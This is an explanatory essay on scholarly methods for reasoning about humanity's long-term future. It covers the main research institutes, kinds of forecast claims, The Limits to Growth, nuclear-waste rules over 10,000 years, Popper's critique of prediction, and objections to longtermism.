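# Scholarly reasoning about humanity's long-term future: its methods, its justification and its critics

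## Who studies humanity's long-term future, and why it became a subject

The study of humanity's long-term future is a small area of academic research on what may happen to human beings over the coming decades, centuries and millennia. Philosophers, economists and psychologists do most of the work, and the best-known university groups date from 2005 or later. Researchers ask whether humanity will survive, what technologies it may build, how many people will live and how well, and whether anything people do today makes a lasting difference to these outcomes. They disagree, sometimes sharply, about how much of this anyone can know.

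Researchers who study the future of humanity ask how the fundamental features of the human condition may change or stay the same in the long run. They leave out details, short-term ups and downs and anything that affects only a limited part of life. Without these limits the subject would be too big to study, since it would include everything from next Thursday's breakfast to next year's scientific discoveries, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), and no series of books could cover it. The limits exclude the question of who wins the next election but arguably not whether people will still live in states in the year 3000. Bostrom grants that reasonable people can disagree about which features are fundamental, but he thinks some qualify by almost any standard: whether and when life from Earth dies out, whether it spreads through the galaxy, whether human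 biology changes radically, whether machine intelligence overtakes biological intelligence, whether population explodes, and whether life gets much better or much worse. Narrower questions, about method or about one particular technology, belong to the subject so far as their answers bear on these large ones.

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families of scenarios. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, not a prediction. Humanity may go extinct, civilisation may repeatedly collapse and recover, development may plateau, or people may change so much that their descendants become "posthuman", with capacities far beyond those of anyone now alive.

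### How the future became a subject

Every major religion has a teaching about the destiny of humanity or the end of the world. The philosophers Kant, Hegel and Marx looked for a direction in human history as a whole, and science fiction writers later took up the theme. Bostrom complains that few people in this tradition tried to form correct beliefs about the future. In his view, most used the subject to express hopes and fears, satirise their own society or rally a movement. He considers this as harmless as writing fantasy, but wants to keep it separate from speculation meant to be judged on its literal plausibility. His complaint is a little unfair to the theologians and Marx, who believed their own claims about the future.

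Another, simpler reason the subject came late is that for most of history nobody had cause to think the material future would differ from the past. Bostrom takes this point from the economist Robert Heilbroner, who argued in *Visions of the Future* (1995) that expectations have passed through three phases. Through prehistory and most of recorded history, people foresaw triumph or ruin for their dynasties but no change in how rulers or peasants would live. From about 1700, people in the industrialising countries came to believe that science could master nature, and the future looked inviting. After the Second World War, people saw danger and impersonal forces ahead as well as promise.

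Bostrom calls this thesis bold, and "exactly three" is surely too neat, but the slow change behind the first phase is easy to check. His figures put the human population at about 5 million people 10,000 years ago and about 200 million in the year 1. That fortyfold rise took some 8,000 years, so growth averaged less than 0.05 per cent a year, or a little over 1 per cent in a generation. Population is only a rough stand-in for technology. Still, nobody could have noticed change at that pace without long records and archaeology, and people had neither. Anyone who did notice a trend could have taken it for the rising half of a cycle. Bostrom notes that the Maya and many ancient Greeks thought of history as cyclical, and someone who holds that view will expect decay to undo any growth.

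Forecasting became a profession after the Second World War. At the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that began by advising the US Air Force, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Their colleague Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of nuclear war and its aftermath. By the end of the 1960s, the wider futures studies movement had its own societies and journals. Most of this work concerned the next few decades, and the year 2000 was a popular target date.

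### The research groups since 2005

Later groups looked much further ahead, and extinction was one of their main concerns. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, and brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to work on what they called big-picture questions for human civilisation. Anders Sandberg tells its story from the inside in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) and warns that he is not unbiased. James Martin, a writer on technology who saw this century as make-or-break, provided the first money. In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they sometimes wrote on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

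Their first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Over time, Sandberg writes, the staff came to focus on technologies that could change the human condition, global catastrophic and existential risks, and method, or "how to think well about these highly uncertain things". In 2008 they held a conference and published a book on global catastrophic risks, and Sandberg traces the academic community around the subject largely to that conference. A year later Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Its chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), which led much of the institute's later work to focus on AI.

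The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In their closing statement, its staff attributed the closure to administrative trouble with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which they said froze their fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is only the staff's account. They also listed among the institute's main contributions showing that rigorous research on such large questions is possible, which many critics of the field deny.

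Cambridge followed in 2012, when the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its purpose, according to its *About us* page, was "ensuring that our own species has a long-term future". The page traces this purpose to Rees's argument that the present century is special because, for the first time in the Earth's 45 million centuries, one species holds the planet's future in its hands. The centre's first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015. Its staff work on biological and environmental risks, risks from AI, and how to manage extreme technological risk in general. The centre was still open in September 2026, when Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity listed it as one of its three research centres.

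The Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2018, had a more abstract focus. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good impartially, meaning that nobody's welfare counts for more because of who they are. The long-term future was a large part of this work, alongside animal welfare, charitable giving and the theory of decisions under uncertainty. The institute closed at the end of July 2025.

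The youngest of the four is the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues launched in 2022. Unlike the Oxford philosophers, who mostly built arguments, its researchers collect numerical forecasts about AI, biological weapons and nuclear risk from panels of experts and skilled forecasters. They also ask for conditional forecasts, such as how likely a nuclear war is if governments adopt a particular policy and how likely it is if they do not. In its launch announcement, the institute also promised work on questions that cannot be settled for a very long time. One method for these is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers, because the true answer will come too late to be used for scoring. The institute was still operating in 2026, so two of the four groups survive. Neither is at Oxford, though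 former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute continue its research there and elsewhere.

### Five terms

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, stated as a number between 0 and 1. A demographer who thinks that fewer people will probably be alive in 2200 than today might have a credence of 0.7 in that proposition. A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened in a chosen class of past cases. If a river has flooded in 5 of the past 100 years, the base rate of floods is 5 per cent a year. A sensible person would roughly match their credence in a flood to that base rate, but there are no past cases of human extinction to count.

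*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A vaccine programme with a 1 in 100 chance of saving 10,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 100 lives. In this calculation a very large outcome can make up for a very small probability, and much of the dispute about the far future is over whether to accept that.

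An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived its arrival. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* uses a narrower definition, a risk that threatens the existence of the entire species, which excludes such a tyranny. *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* (2022), an E-International Relations essay for students of world politics, describes researchers as divided over the term's boundaries but mostly agreed on the core cases: nuclear winter, a pandemic (perhaps an engineered one) that infects everybody, and AI that destroys humanity.

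*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) contrast it with familiar appeals to plan for climate change or poverty, which usually concern decades or perhaps a century. Longtermists think about thousands or even millions of years. A longtermist choosing where to bury nuclear waste would take seriously the possibility that a site might leak in the year 12,000. *Strong longtermism* holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today, chiefly because so many people may live then.

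### Three things often run together

A person can easily study the long-term future or existential risk without studying the other, or without believing that the far future should dominate present choices. The two fields and the belief are commonly treated as a single package, and the essay from E-International Relations refers to "long-termism/x-risk" as one community. This is understandable, since the same few institutes housed all three and some people do accept the whole package.

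People can study the long-term future without holding any particular view about what matters. A demographer can project fertility over several centuries, and a cosmologist can work out how long the stars will burn, without thinking that either result should change what a government does next year. The subject also does not have to be catastrophe. Only one of Bostrom's four families of scenarios is named for extinction.

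Existential risk is worth studying even apart from the distant future, because a disaster could kill everyone now alive. Most people need no theory about future generations to want to prevent that. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue along these lines in a chapter subtitled "Longtermism's Limited Role", which is on the Global Priorities Institute's publication list. They hold that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which considers the interests of present citizens, is enough to justify this.

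The same list is good evidence that a scholar can spend years on both subjects and still reject the conclusion about present choices. David Thorstad worked at the institute, co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, and is one of the more persistent critics of strong longtermism. His papers there include "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk". Greaves and colleagues included critics as well as supporters in their volume, and treated how far anyone can predict or control the far future as an open question. Someone could also accept strong longtermism but care little about extinction, because they think the quality of a long future matters more than whether there is one. An objection to strong longtermism is therefore not, by itself, a reason against asking what may happen in 500 years.

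### Why assumptions about the long run are hard to avoid

Bostrom argues that we should not ignore the distant future, however remote it seems, because governments already make decisions that affect it. Today's decisions about climate, nuclear waste, biodiversity, population, economic development and research funding have long-term effects, and people who argue about them rely on assumptions about humanity's future that they seldom state. For example, a government that buries spent fuel under a warning sign assumes something about who will live there in several thousand years and what they will be able to read.

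Suppose an economist wants to know how much a country should pay now to prevent £1 of climate damage in 200 years. She gives later people's welfare the same weight as ours, and assumes that an extra pound does half as much good to someone twice as rich. The answer then depends only on how rich the victims will be compared with us. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people in 200 years will be about 52 times as rich as we are, and preventing the damage is worth about 2p today. If incomes grow by 1 per cent a year, they will be about 7 times as rich, and preventing it is worth about 14p. This sevenfold difference in what the country should pay comes from a forecast of economic growth over two centuries, and a minister who sees only the final figure may never learn that it depends on such a forecast.

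The science policy scholars Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology in 2001, called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. They held that a society instead needs a base of knowledge, the capacity to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and resilient institutions that can adapt in time. Bostrom argues that each item he examines from this list depends on prediction. Learning from experience helps only if past lessons will still apply. Watching the present closely helps only if present trends are some guide to the future, and identifying resilient institutions requires a forecast. He adds in a footnote that even lifting a glass depends on predicting that the drink will quench one's thirst.

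This reply counters the claim that prediction is irrelevant, but it gives the field only limited support. The predictions Bostrom uncovers are mostly short-range or very general, so a planner could accept all of them and still refuse to say anything about the year 3000. She can reasonably refuse when she can change course later. She can revise a research budget every year, for example, and adapting as she goes may well serve her better than a long-range plan. Refusing is much harder to defend for buried waste, an extinct species or carbon already in the air, because her successors cannot easily undo the decision and its effects will continue whether or not she has a view about them. In those cases, she makes an assumption about the long run by acting. If she writes it down, as the economist can write down her 2 per cent, other people can at least tell her why they think it is wrong.

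## What makes a claim about the far future a scholarly claim

Bostrom distinguishes symbolic futures from literal claims, and this distinction gives a first test of whether a claim about the far future is scholarly. George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* presents a symbolic future, so it isn't refuted by what Britain was like in 1984. A demographer who publishes an estimate of the world's population in 2200 is making a literal claim and must answer a colleague who thinks her birth rates are wrong.

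Whether a claim about the far future is scholarly depends on how its author wants readers to judge it. A scholar has to say what would count for and against the claim, which depends on what kind of claim it is. Waiting to see what comes true cannot settle whether a claim is scholarly, because a careful estimate may turn out wrong and a guess may be lucky. Before the Chicago world's fair of 1893, prominent Americans offered their predictions for the next hundred years. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?*, people in that period saw speculation about the future largely as entertainment, yet some of it came surprisingly close. Sincerity is not enough either, since a prophet can mean every word literally and give nobody a way to find out whether he is mistaken.

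### Five kinds of claim

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a credence attached, that someone can later score. An example is "There is a 70 per cent chance that fewer people will be alive in 2200 than today." Forecasters support such claims with past trends, base rates and their own record on questions that have already closed. If the population turns out to be higher, this forecaster scores worse than a rival who said 40 per cent, but the outcome doesn't refute her forecast, because she gave it a 30 per cent chance. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent. Judging other forecasts requires a large number of them, to check whether, for example, events given a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time. Nobody alive today will score a forecast for 2200, so readers have to judge it by the forecaster's reasons and by how well she and others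 have done over shorter periods.

A *conditional forecast* has the form "if x is done, y results", as in "if governments pay parents a year's wages for each child, births will rise by a tenth within 20 years". Support for this forecast would come from countries that have tried such payments. It fails only if governments pay and births do not rise as predicted. If they never pay, the forecast goes untested. This is a problem for anyone who issues warnings, because when people heed a warning, its condition is never met. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain industrial gases would destroy much of the ozone layer if factories went on releasing them. Governments restricted the gases, so nobody will observe the full result of continued release.

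A *projection* is what follows from a model if stated assumptions hold. If women everywhere have 1.5 children each, when about 2.1 would keep numbers steady, each generation is 1.5/2.1 times the size of the one before. After six generations, or roughly 180 years, a generation is (1.5/2.1)⁶, or about 13 per cent, the size of the first. A critic can refute this projection by finding a mistake in the arithmetic or the model. Evidence that women had more children than assumed would not refute it, though the critic could fairly call it useless. The projection becomes a forecast when somebody asserts that the assumptions will hold.

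A *scenario* describes a possible future without predicting it. One scenario might be a world in 2200 where most people live in a few dozen enormous cities and governments compete for immigrants. Planners use scenarios to notice things they had overlooked. A scenario fails if its parts contradict one another or conflict with what is already known. Beyond that, the usual test is plausibility, which is a vague standard. In *Negotiating Plausibility*, Selin (2014) describes a project on the future of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Its organisers accepted only plausible visions and then asked a range of interested groups to assess them. She acknowledges that the organisers therefore had to decide how to establish plausibility and whose opinion should count.

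A *possibility claim* is a claim that something can happen, regardless of whether or when it will, such as "The Earth could feed 20 billion people." For claims about technology, Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, in which researchers use established physical laws and computer simulation to work out how a machine that nobody can yet build would behave. A critic can refute such a claim by showing that the machine would break a physical law or exceed what any material can bear, but not by pointing out that nobody has built it after a century. Bostrom grants that the method will not always give an undisputed answer.

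People shift between these kinds of claim without noticing. "The population could reach 11 billion by 2100" might be a projection when a demographer writes it, a possibility claim when she defends it, and a forecast when a newspaper prints it.

### *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known slide of this sort began in 1972, when Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth*. They wrote it for the Club of Rome, an association of business people, scientists and officials concerned about the world's long-term problems. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology they had built World3, a computer model in which feedback loops connect population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model, some of what factories produce goes into building more factories, so output grows. Growth also uses up the richest ores,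 so mining takes a rising share of investment and leaves less for everything else. The model runs from 1900 to 2100, recalculating every quantity at each step.

For their "standard run", the team assumed no major change in the relationships that had governed world development. In the model, industry and population grew into the 21st century until the cost of extracting resources made industry decline, followed by food and population. When the team doubled the resources, the economy grew for longer before pollution made it decline. When they assumed early limits on both births and investment, the model world levelled off without a crash.

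These runs were projections, and the team presented them as such. They warned that the curves were not exact predictions for any given year, and they left the vertical scales off their graphs so that readers would look at the shapes rather than the numbers. But they also concluded that if present growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result would be a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity. The phrase "most probable" makes this a conditional forecast, so the defence that the book contained only projections is too generous.

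Many critics went further and judged the book as if it had made dated, unconditional forecasts. They most often attacked a table of how long known reserves of various minerals would last. If reserves would last *s* years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r* per year, they last ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years. For oil, the team took *s* as 31 and *r* as 3.9 per cent, which gives 20 years. In *Forbes* in 1989, the journalist Ronald Bailey reported this as a prediction that oil would run out by 1992. The same table also showed oil lasting 50 years if reserves were five times as large. Bailey had mistaken a projection for a forecast. The arithmetic was correct, but the assumption of fixed reserves failed because oil companies kept finding oil.

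A group at the University of Sussex made a better criticism by examining the model's assumptions. In *Models of Doom* (1973), Cole, Freeman and colleagues added steady technical progress to the parts of the model that lacked it, such as resource discovery and pollution control, and found that they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. This shows that the collapse depended on a pessimistic assumption about technology, which readers of the projection need to know, but it does not show that the world is safe.

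Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*, compared the runs with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the data were close to the standard run. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, used a later version of the model and found the closest match with two other runs, one with twice the resources and one with very rapid technical progress. Growth stops fairly soon in both, but only the run with doubled resources ends in collapse. The runs look much alike while the model economy is growing and diverge only around the time the data end. The matches are therefore good evidence that the team had the growth years right but weak evidence about a later collapse, so these papers do not vindicate the book, although its supporters often cite them as if they did.

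The condition itself is also ambiguous. Women had more than four children on average in 1972 and now have little more than two. That could be a "major change" in the system, in which case the conditional forecast went untested, or it could be the system working as usual, since birth rates in World3 also fall as people get richer. The book does not settle this, so a defender can choose the answer afterwards and never have to admit that the forecast failed.

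### Ten thousand years of nuclear waste

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to decide what counts as adequate evidence about the next 10,000 years. Its 1985 rules for burying spent fuel and other long-lived radioactive waste appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Nuclear Power Operations* (2015). The agency asks for "reasonable assurance" that radiation doses from stored waste stay low, but for a "reasonable expectation" when the waste is buried. It concedes that proof over such long periods "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". Officials decide on the record in front of them, as a court would, without having to wait for the outcome.

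The agency quantifies this expectation by limiting how much of each radioactive substance may escape over 10,000 years, in proportion to the amount buried. For waste containing elements heavier than uranium, the limit is 100 curies of plutonium (a curie is a unit of radioactivity) for every million curies buried, so a site holding 3 million curies may release 300. Substances share the allowance, so 150 curies of plutonium and 150 of americium, which has the same limit, would use it up at that site. Analysts then list the events and processes that might disturb the site, estimate the releases from each and combine the results into one probability distribution. The chance of exceeding the limit must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit below 1 in 1,000.

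The agency lets analysts ignore any category of event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in the whole period. They may not count on guards, fences or maintenance for more than 100 years. The agency also requires measures that do not depend on a calculation: durable markers, both natural and engineered barriers, a site away from valuable minerals, and a design that lets people remove the waste for some time afterwards. In the Federal Register in 1985, it described such requirements as "equally important" to the rest.

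The first test of such claims was the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for waste from American weapons programmes, 655 metres down in a bed of salt in New Mexico. Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth (1991), in *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, cite earlier calculations in which nothing escaped from the undisturbed site for 50,000 years. Physicists and geologists could say a good deal about salt and plutonium, but the main worry was that people might drill into the waste without knowing it was there.

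No experiment could answer that question, so Sandia National Laboratories assembled sixteen experts in four teams. They toured the site, received some training in probability and spent about two weeks each on the problem before specialists interviewed them to obtain their estimates. The Boston team started from ways of breaking into the site and worked back to the kinds of society that might do it. It also wrote some highly detailed stories, which Hora and colleagues considered useful for showing the range of possible futures but improbable because they were so specific. The Southwest team worked forwards, estimating the chance that political control would last, the chances of various technological paths given that, and the chance of intrusion given both. It then multiplied and added these to get an overall chance of intrusion. One Washington team based its futures on how fast people would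 consume resources, and the other considered every combination of a few factors such as climate, prices and government control.

The teams all doubted that the United States would control the site for 10,000 years, and the three that directly addressed whether technology would be more advanced in the far future put the chance, on average, slightly above 70 per cent. They disagreed widely about intrusion. The most similar question they answered was whether someone looking for resources would break in at least once, and they put the chance at about 1, 4, 7 and 20 per cent. The disagreement was greater within the Boston team. Asked by letter about wells for injecting waste underground, three members gave rates that imply probabilities of 1, 29 and 82 per cent.

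Hora and colleagues refused to average the teams' figures because the teams had defined intrusion differently. They suggested that the reasoning might be worth more than the numbers, which seems right. The lists of ways people might intrude were useful whichever experts were right. The numbers had the form of forecasts, but nobody will check them against what happens, and several of the experts must have been badly wrong.

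The Department of Energy, which runs the site, nevertheless needed a figure for the rate of intrusion. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* records that the department chose to predict it from subjective judgement. Neill (1995), in *Non-Conservative Assumptions in the 1992 Performance Assessment*, objected that the intrusion probabilities came from improper elicitation and led the department to underestimate releases. There is some reason to think the figures were low. The two teams that counted boreholes expected 0.86 and 0.93 per square mile before drilling for resources ended, or about a third of a borehole per square kilometre. EPA's guidance had allowed for up to 30 per square kilometre over 10,000 years, about ninety times as many, although this was an upper limit and not an estimate.

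In 1996 EPA largely replaced expert judgement on this question with fixed assumptions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consideration of drilling events in performance assessments* (2006) requires analysts to count the wells drilled in the surrounding basin over the past 100 years and assume that drilling continues at the same rate and with the same methods. For mining, they must assume a 1 in 100 chance in each century, according to the text that FindLaw (2025) reproduces. Over 100 centuries, the chance of mining at least once is therefore 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). EPA presumably did not expect people in the year 9000 to use 20th-century drills, but it had replaced a forecast that nobody could defend with a projection based on published assumptions.

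The assumptions can differ considerably from what experts believe. Both teams that counted boreholes thought drilling for resources would end within 300 to 500 years. According to EPA's *CARD 33* (1998), the department assumed in its application that drilling would continue for all 10,000 years, at a slower rate in the first 700. Neither version establishes what will happen, but the assumptions let officials decide whether the site met the rule without pretending to know whether anyone will drill into it.

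The proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada led to the same division of labour over a longer period. In 1995 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that scientists could assess the site's geology for about a million years, but had no scientific basis for estimating the probability of human intrusion. In 2004 a federal court struck down EPA's 10,000-year limit for the site, partly because it departed from the academy's advice, and in 2008 EPA extended its standard to a million years. Analysts handle intrusion by assuming a single borehole and calculating its effects.

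### Whether one can prepare without predicting

These cases help in judging the claim that preparing for the future does not require accurate prediction. Crow and Sarewitz made this claim in *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation* to rebut an excuse that supporters of research funding often gave, that nobody can prepare for the effects of science because nobody can predict where it will lead. Crow and Sarewitz accepted that nobody could predict the impacts of nanotechnology, but denied that this was a reason not to prepare.

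They then made a fair number of predictions. They thought the earliest useful products might be sensors, and suggested that those able to detect who will fall ill could undermine health insurance, which works by pooling people whose risks nobody can tell apart. They wanted researchers to study how societies had responded to past technologies, to anticipate the likely course of later ones, and to monitor nanotechnology as it developed. So they did not object to rough, conditional forecasts that people revise as they go. Bostrom's reply, that their alternatives to prediction themselves depend on it, therefore does little to weaken their programme, which already included modest prediction of this kind.

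The fact that we need predictions to prepare does not show that anyone can predict the distant future, and Bostrom says so himself. His stronger argument is that there may be traps people can avoid only by seeing them in advance. A policy of watching and adapting, which works when the first sign of trouble is small and reversible, would fail against such traps because the first sign would be the disaster itself.

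Buried waste comes close to being such a trap, because EPA does not let planners assume that any institution will be watching when a leak starts. But the agency made little progress with detailed prediction. The long-range claims that held up best were physical claims about salt and radioactive decay, and one very general claim that people dig where there is something worth digging for. Because of that last claim, EPA tells planners to avoid places with valuable minerals unless other advantages compensate. Even a sound prediction does not always determine where waste is buried, since the New Mexico site lies in a basin where people drill for oil and gas.

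Bostrom's reply therefore gives planners a reason to look for predictions of that general sort and to prefer measures, such as a second barrier, that work whichever detailed forecast is right. It does not justify trusting a figure for how often people will drill in the year 7000.

### Working standards

The two cases suggest some rules for anyone who makes or reads claims of this sort.

- State which kind of claim it is, and use the same kind in the summary as in the analysis. The team behind *The Limits to Growth* offered projections in their graphs and a conditional forecast in their conclusions, and people have argued about it for fifty years.
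- Write a condition so that a stranger could tell whether it came about. "No major change" is too loose.
- Separate what depends on physics from what depends on people. A calculation that salt will hold for 50,000 years lends no support to an estimate of how often people will drill.
- Where there is no evidence for a number, choose one openly and call it an assumption, as EPA did with its 1 in 100 chance of mining per century.
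- Publish disagreements before averaging them. An average of 1, 29 and 82 per cent would have looked like moderate confidence.
- Say when rival claims will start to differ in what they lead one to expect, and do not count agreement with the data before then as a success for one of them.

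## Whether the distant future can be known in principle

Claims about buried waste were most reliable about salt and plutonium and least reliable about what people would do. The philosopher Karl Popper thought nobody could ever predict the course of human history, however much they knew about its past. Another possibility is that social scientists only lack data and will do better in time.

### Popper's argument

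Popper gave a short version of his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" to mean an approach to social science whose main aim is to predict history by finding laws or trends in it. One of his targets was Marxism, which he had accepted for a time in his youth. He later described it as a trap, in which people reason that if science has proved that socialism must come, anyone who resists it only adds to the bloodshed and everyone has a duty to help bring it about.

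He summed up his case in five statements, which the computer scientist Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, reproduces. The first three carry the argument:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

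The other two are the conclusions that no science of history can do what theoretical physics does and that historicism's aim is therefore impossible.

The first premise is hard to deny. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world's wheat eaters would run short of bread within a few decades, partly because farmers were using up the Chilean nitrates they spread on their fields. About ten years later Fritz Haber found a practical way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, and by common estimates roughly half the people now alive eat food grown with the resulting fertiliser. A demographic forecast made in 1898 that left this out would have been badly wrong about the 20th century.

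Popper considered the second premise decisive. Anyone who had predicted Haber's process in full in 1898, with the right pressure, temperature and catalyst, would have discovered it then. Popper also claimed to have a formal proof, and credited its technique to a conversation with, or letter from, Alan Turing in about 1950. Roughly, a computer that tries at noon to predict everything it will have worked out by one o'clock has to go through the same calculations, so it won't finish before one o'clock. The work of predicting also changes what it will have done by then. Popper held that this applies to any predictor, including a whole society of scientists.

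Both versions concern the content of a discovery, and people can often predict something about a discovery without knowing its content. A doctor who starts a five-year drug trial can be fairly sure that in five years she will know whether the drug works. Crookes told chemists that they would have to find a way to fix nitrogen from the air, so he foresaw what the discovery would do without knowing how anyone would make it. Popper's second premise is true of how future inventions work, but it is less secure when applied to what they will be for.

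He also said that his conclusion applies to historical developments only so far as new knowledge may influence them, and that it allows economists, for example, to predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. It rules out a fixed timetable of history, such as a necessary passage from feudalism through capitalism to communism, because an invention could upset any stage. Predictions based on physical limits are still possible. Whatever is discovered about farming, a population of 8 billion cannot grow by 1 per cent a year for 10,000 years, because there would then be about a thousand people for every atom in the Earth.

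Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree. In his view, someone has some ability to predict if they can rule out even one scenario, or if they have a basis for thinking one outcome more probable than another or for criticising one set of probabilities as less reasonable than a rival set. Popper disliked treating probabilities as degrees of belief, but his argument about the growth of knowledge does not show that such probabilities are impossible.

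### What critics of longtermism take from Popper

Masrani writes that Popper proved in 1957 that predicting the future of humanity is impossible, and that the Future of Humanity Institute insisted on trying anyway. This goes beyond what Popper claimed. Masrani also uses Popper's distinction between laws and trends. Laws of physics hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Trends stop, which is why a toddler who grows a foot a year will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani thinks climate scientists can predict far ahead because they rely on laws, such as those behind the greenhouse effect, while longtermists who write about AI or the distant future have only trends.

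He was answering Max Daniel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that predicting the climate and predicting dangerous AI differ in difficulty but not in kind. Daniel pointed out that astronomers and climate scientists make long-range predictions, and asked why longtermists could not also make do with the conditional predictions that Popper allowed. He thought the open question was whether longtermism needs predictions that nobody can make.

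Daniel is right that the difference is one of degree. The temperature in 2100 depends on how much carbon people emit, which depends on the price of solar panels and on future inventions. A climate scientist can use physical laws to calculate temperature from emissions, but not to predict the emissions, so she publishes a separate projection for each of several assumed emission paths. Masrani himself, following the forecaster Nate Silver, says in an appendix that some climate forecasts made 80 or 100 years ahead are basically meaningless. Still, a difference of degree can be very large. Physics determines much of a climate forecast but very little of a forecast of how people will govern themselves in the year 3000.

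Masrani's complaint about extrapolation is less convincing when he applies it to *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They estimate the number of future lives in six scenarios by multiplying the number of centuries by the number of lives per century. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, the estimate is 10⁴ centuries × 10¹⁰ lives per century, or 10¹⁴ lives. If digital minds fill the galaxy, it is 10⁴⁵. These figures are projections from stated assumptions. Masrani says they mistakenly extend a trend for ever, but there is no trend towards a galaxy full of digital minds. The better question is what credence, if any, the larger scenarios deserve.

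Masrani had also argued that expectations about the future are undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures. In *A response to the EA forum* he quotes two objections that this argument would rule out everyday probabilities too. Daniel wrote that by such reasoning he could not have probabilities for how many guests would come to his Christmas party the next day. Elliott Thornley noted that there are infinitely many ways to roll a die, since somebody might shout "1!" or "2!" while it is in the air, but the chance of rolling a 1 is still one in six. These are good answers to a general ban on probabilities, but they do not show that anybody has good probabilities for the far future. People have seen many dice rolls and parties, but no other civilisations.

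Ben Chugg makes a simpler appeal to ignorance in a passage that Matt Ball's website reposted as *More Against Longtermism* (2022). He imagines somebody in the year 1000 trying to influence the present, though she would not have recognised our problems or understood our desires. She could have correctly predicted that people would still fall ill, quarrel over land and love their children. But she would probably have been just as confident that most people would work on farms, which is no longer true of the world as a whole, and it is hard to see how she could have known which of these predictions would hold.

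Chugg's example is partly about whether people can influence the distant future, which is different from whether they can know it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), holds that any action has too many possible consequences for anyone to be justified in expecting it to do appreciable good a billion years from now. Someone could accept this and still claim to know what will happen to the Sun.

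### Errors that grow

Long-range forecasts would be difficult even if nobody ever discovered anything again, because forecasters start from imperfect measurements and small errors grow with each step. In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while and then bore no resemblance to it.

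In a system like this, the error doubles every *d* units of time, so an initial error *e* grows to *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after time *t*. If the forecast is useless once the error reaches *E*, it fails after a time *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*). Because this time depends on the logarithm of the initial error, even a large gain in precision extends the forecast only modestly. If errors double every two days, a meteorologist who measures today's weather a thousand times more accurately can forecast only about 20 days further ahead. In practice she gains less, because the smallest disturbances grow fastest.

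Forecasts about people have the same weakness in more ordinary forms. If a demographer assumes that a population grows by 1 per cent a year when it really grows by 1.1 per cent, her forecast will be about 10 per cent too low after a century. After a thousand years, the real population will be about 2.7 times her forecast. Similarly, a predicted sequence of 20 events, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before, has about a 12 per cent chance of being entirely right.

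Predictions based on unchanging laws of physics can also fail over long periods. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the orbits of the inner planets grow about tenfold every 10 million years. A 15-metre error in the Earth's position today would become 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, after 100 million years. Masrani's contrast between laws and trends therefore leaves out part of the reason astronomy is reliable: planetary errors grow very slowly.

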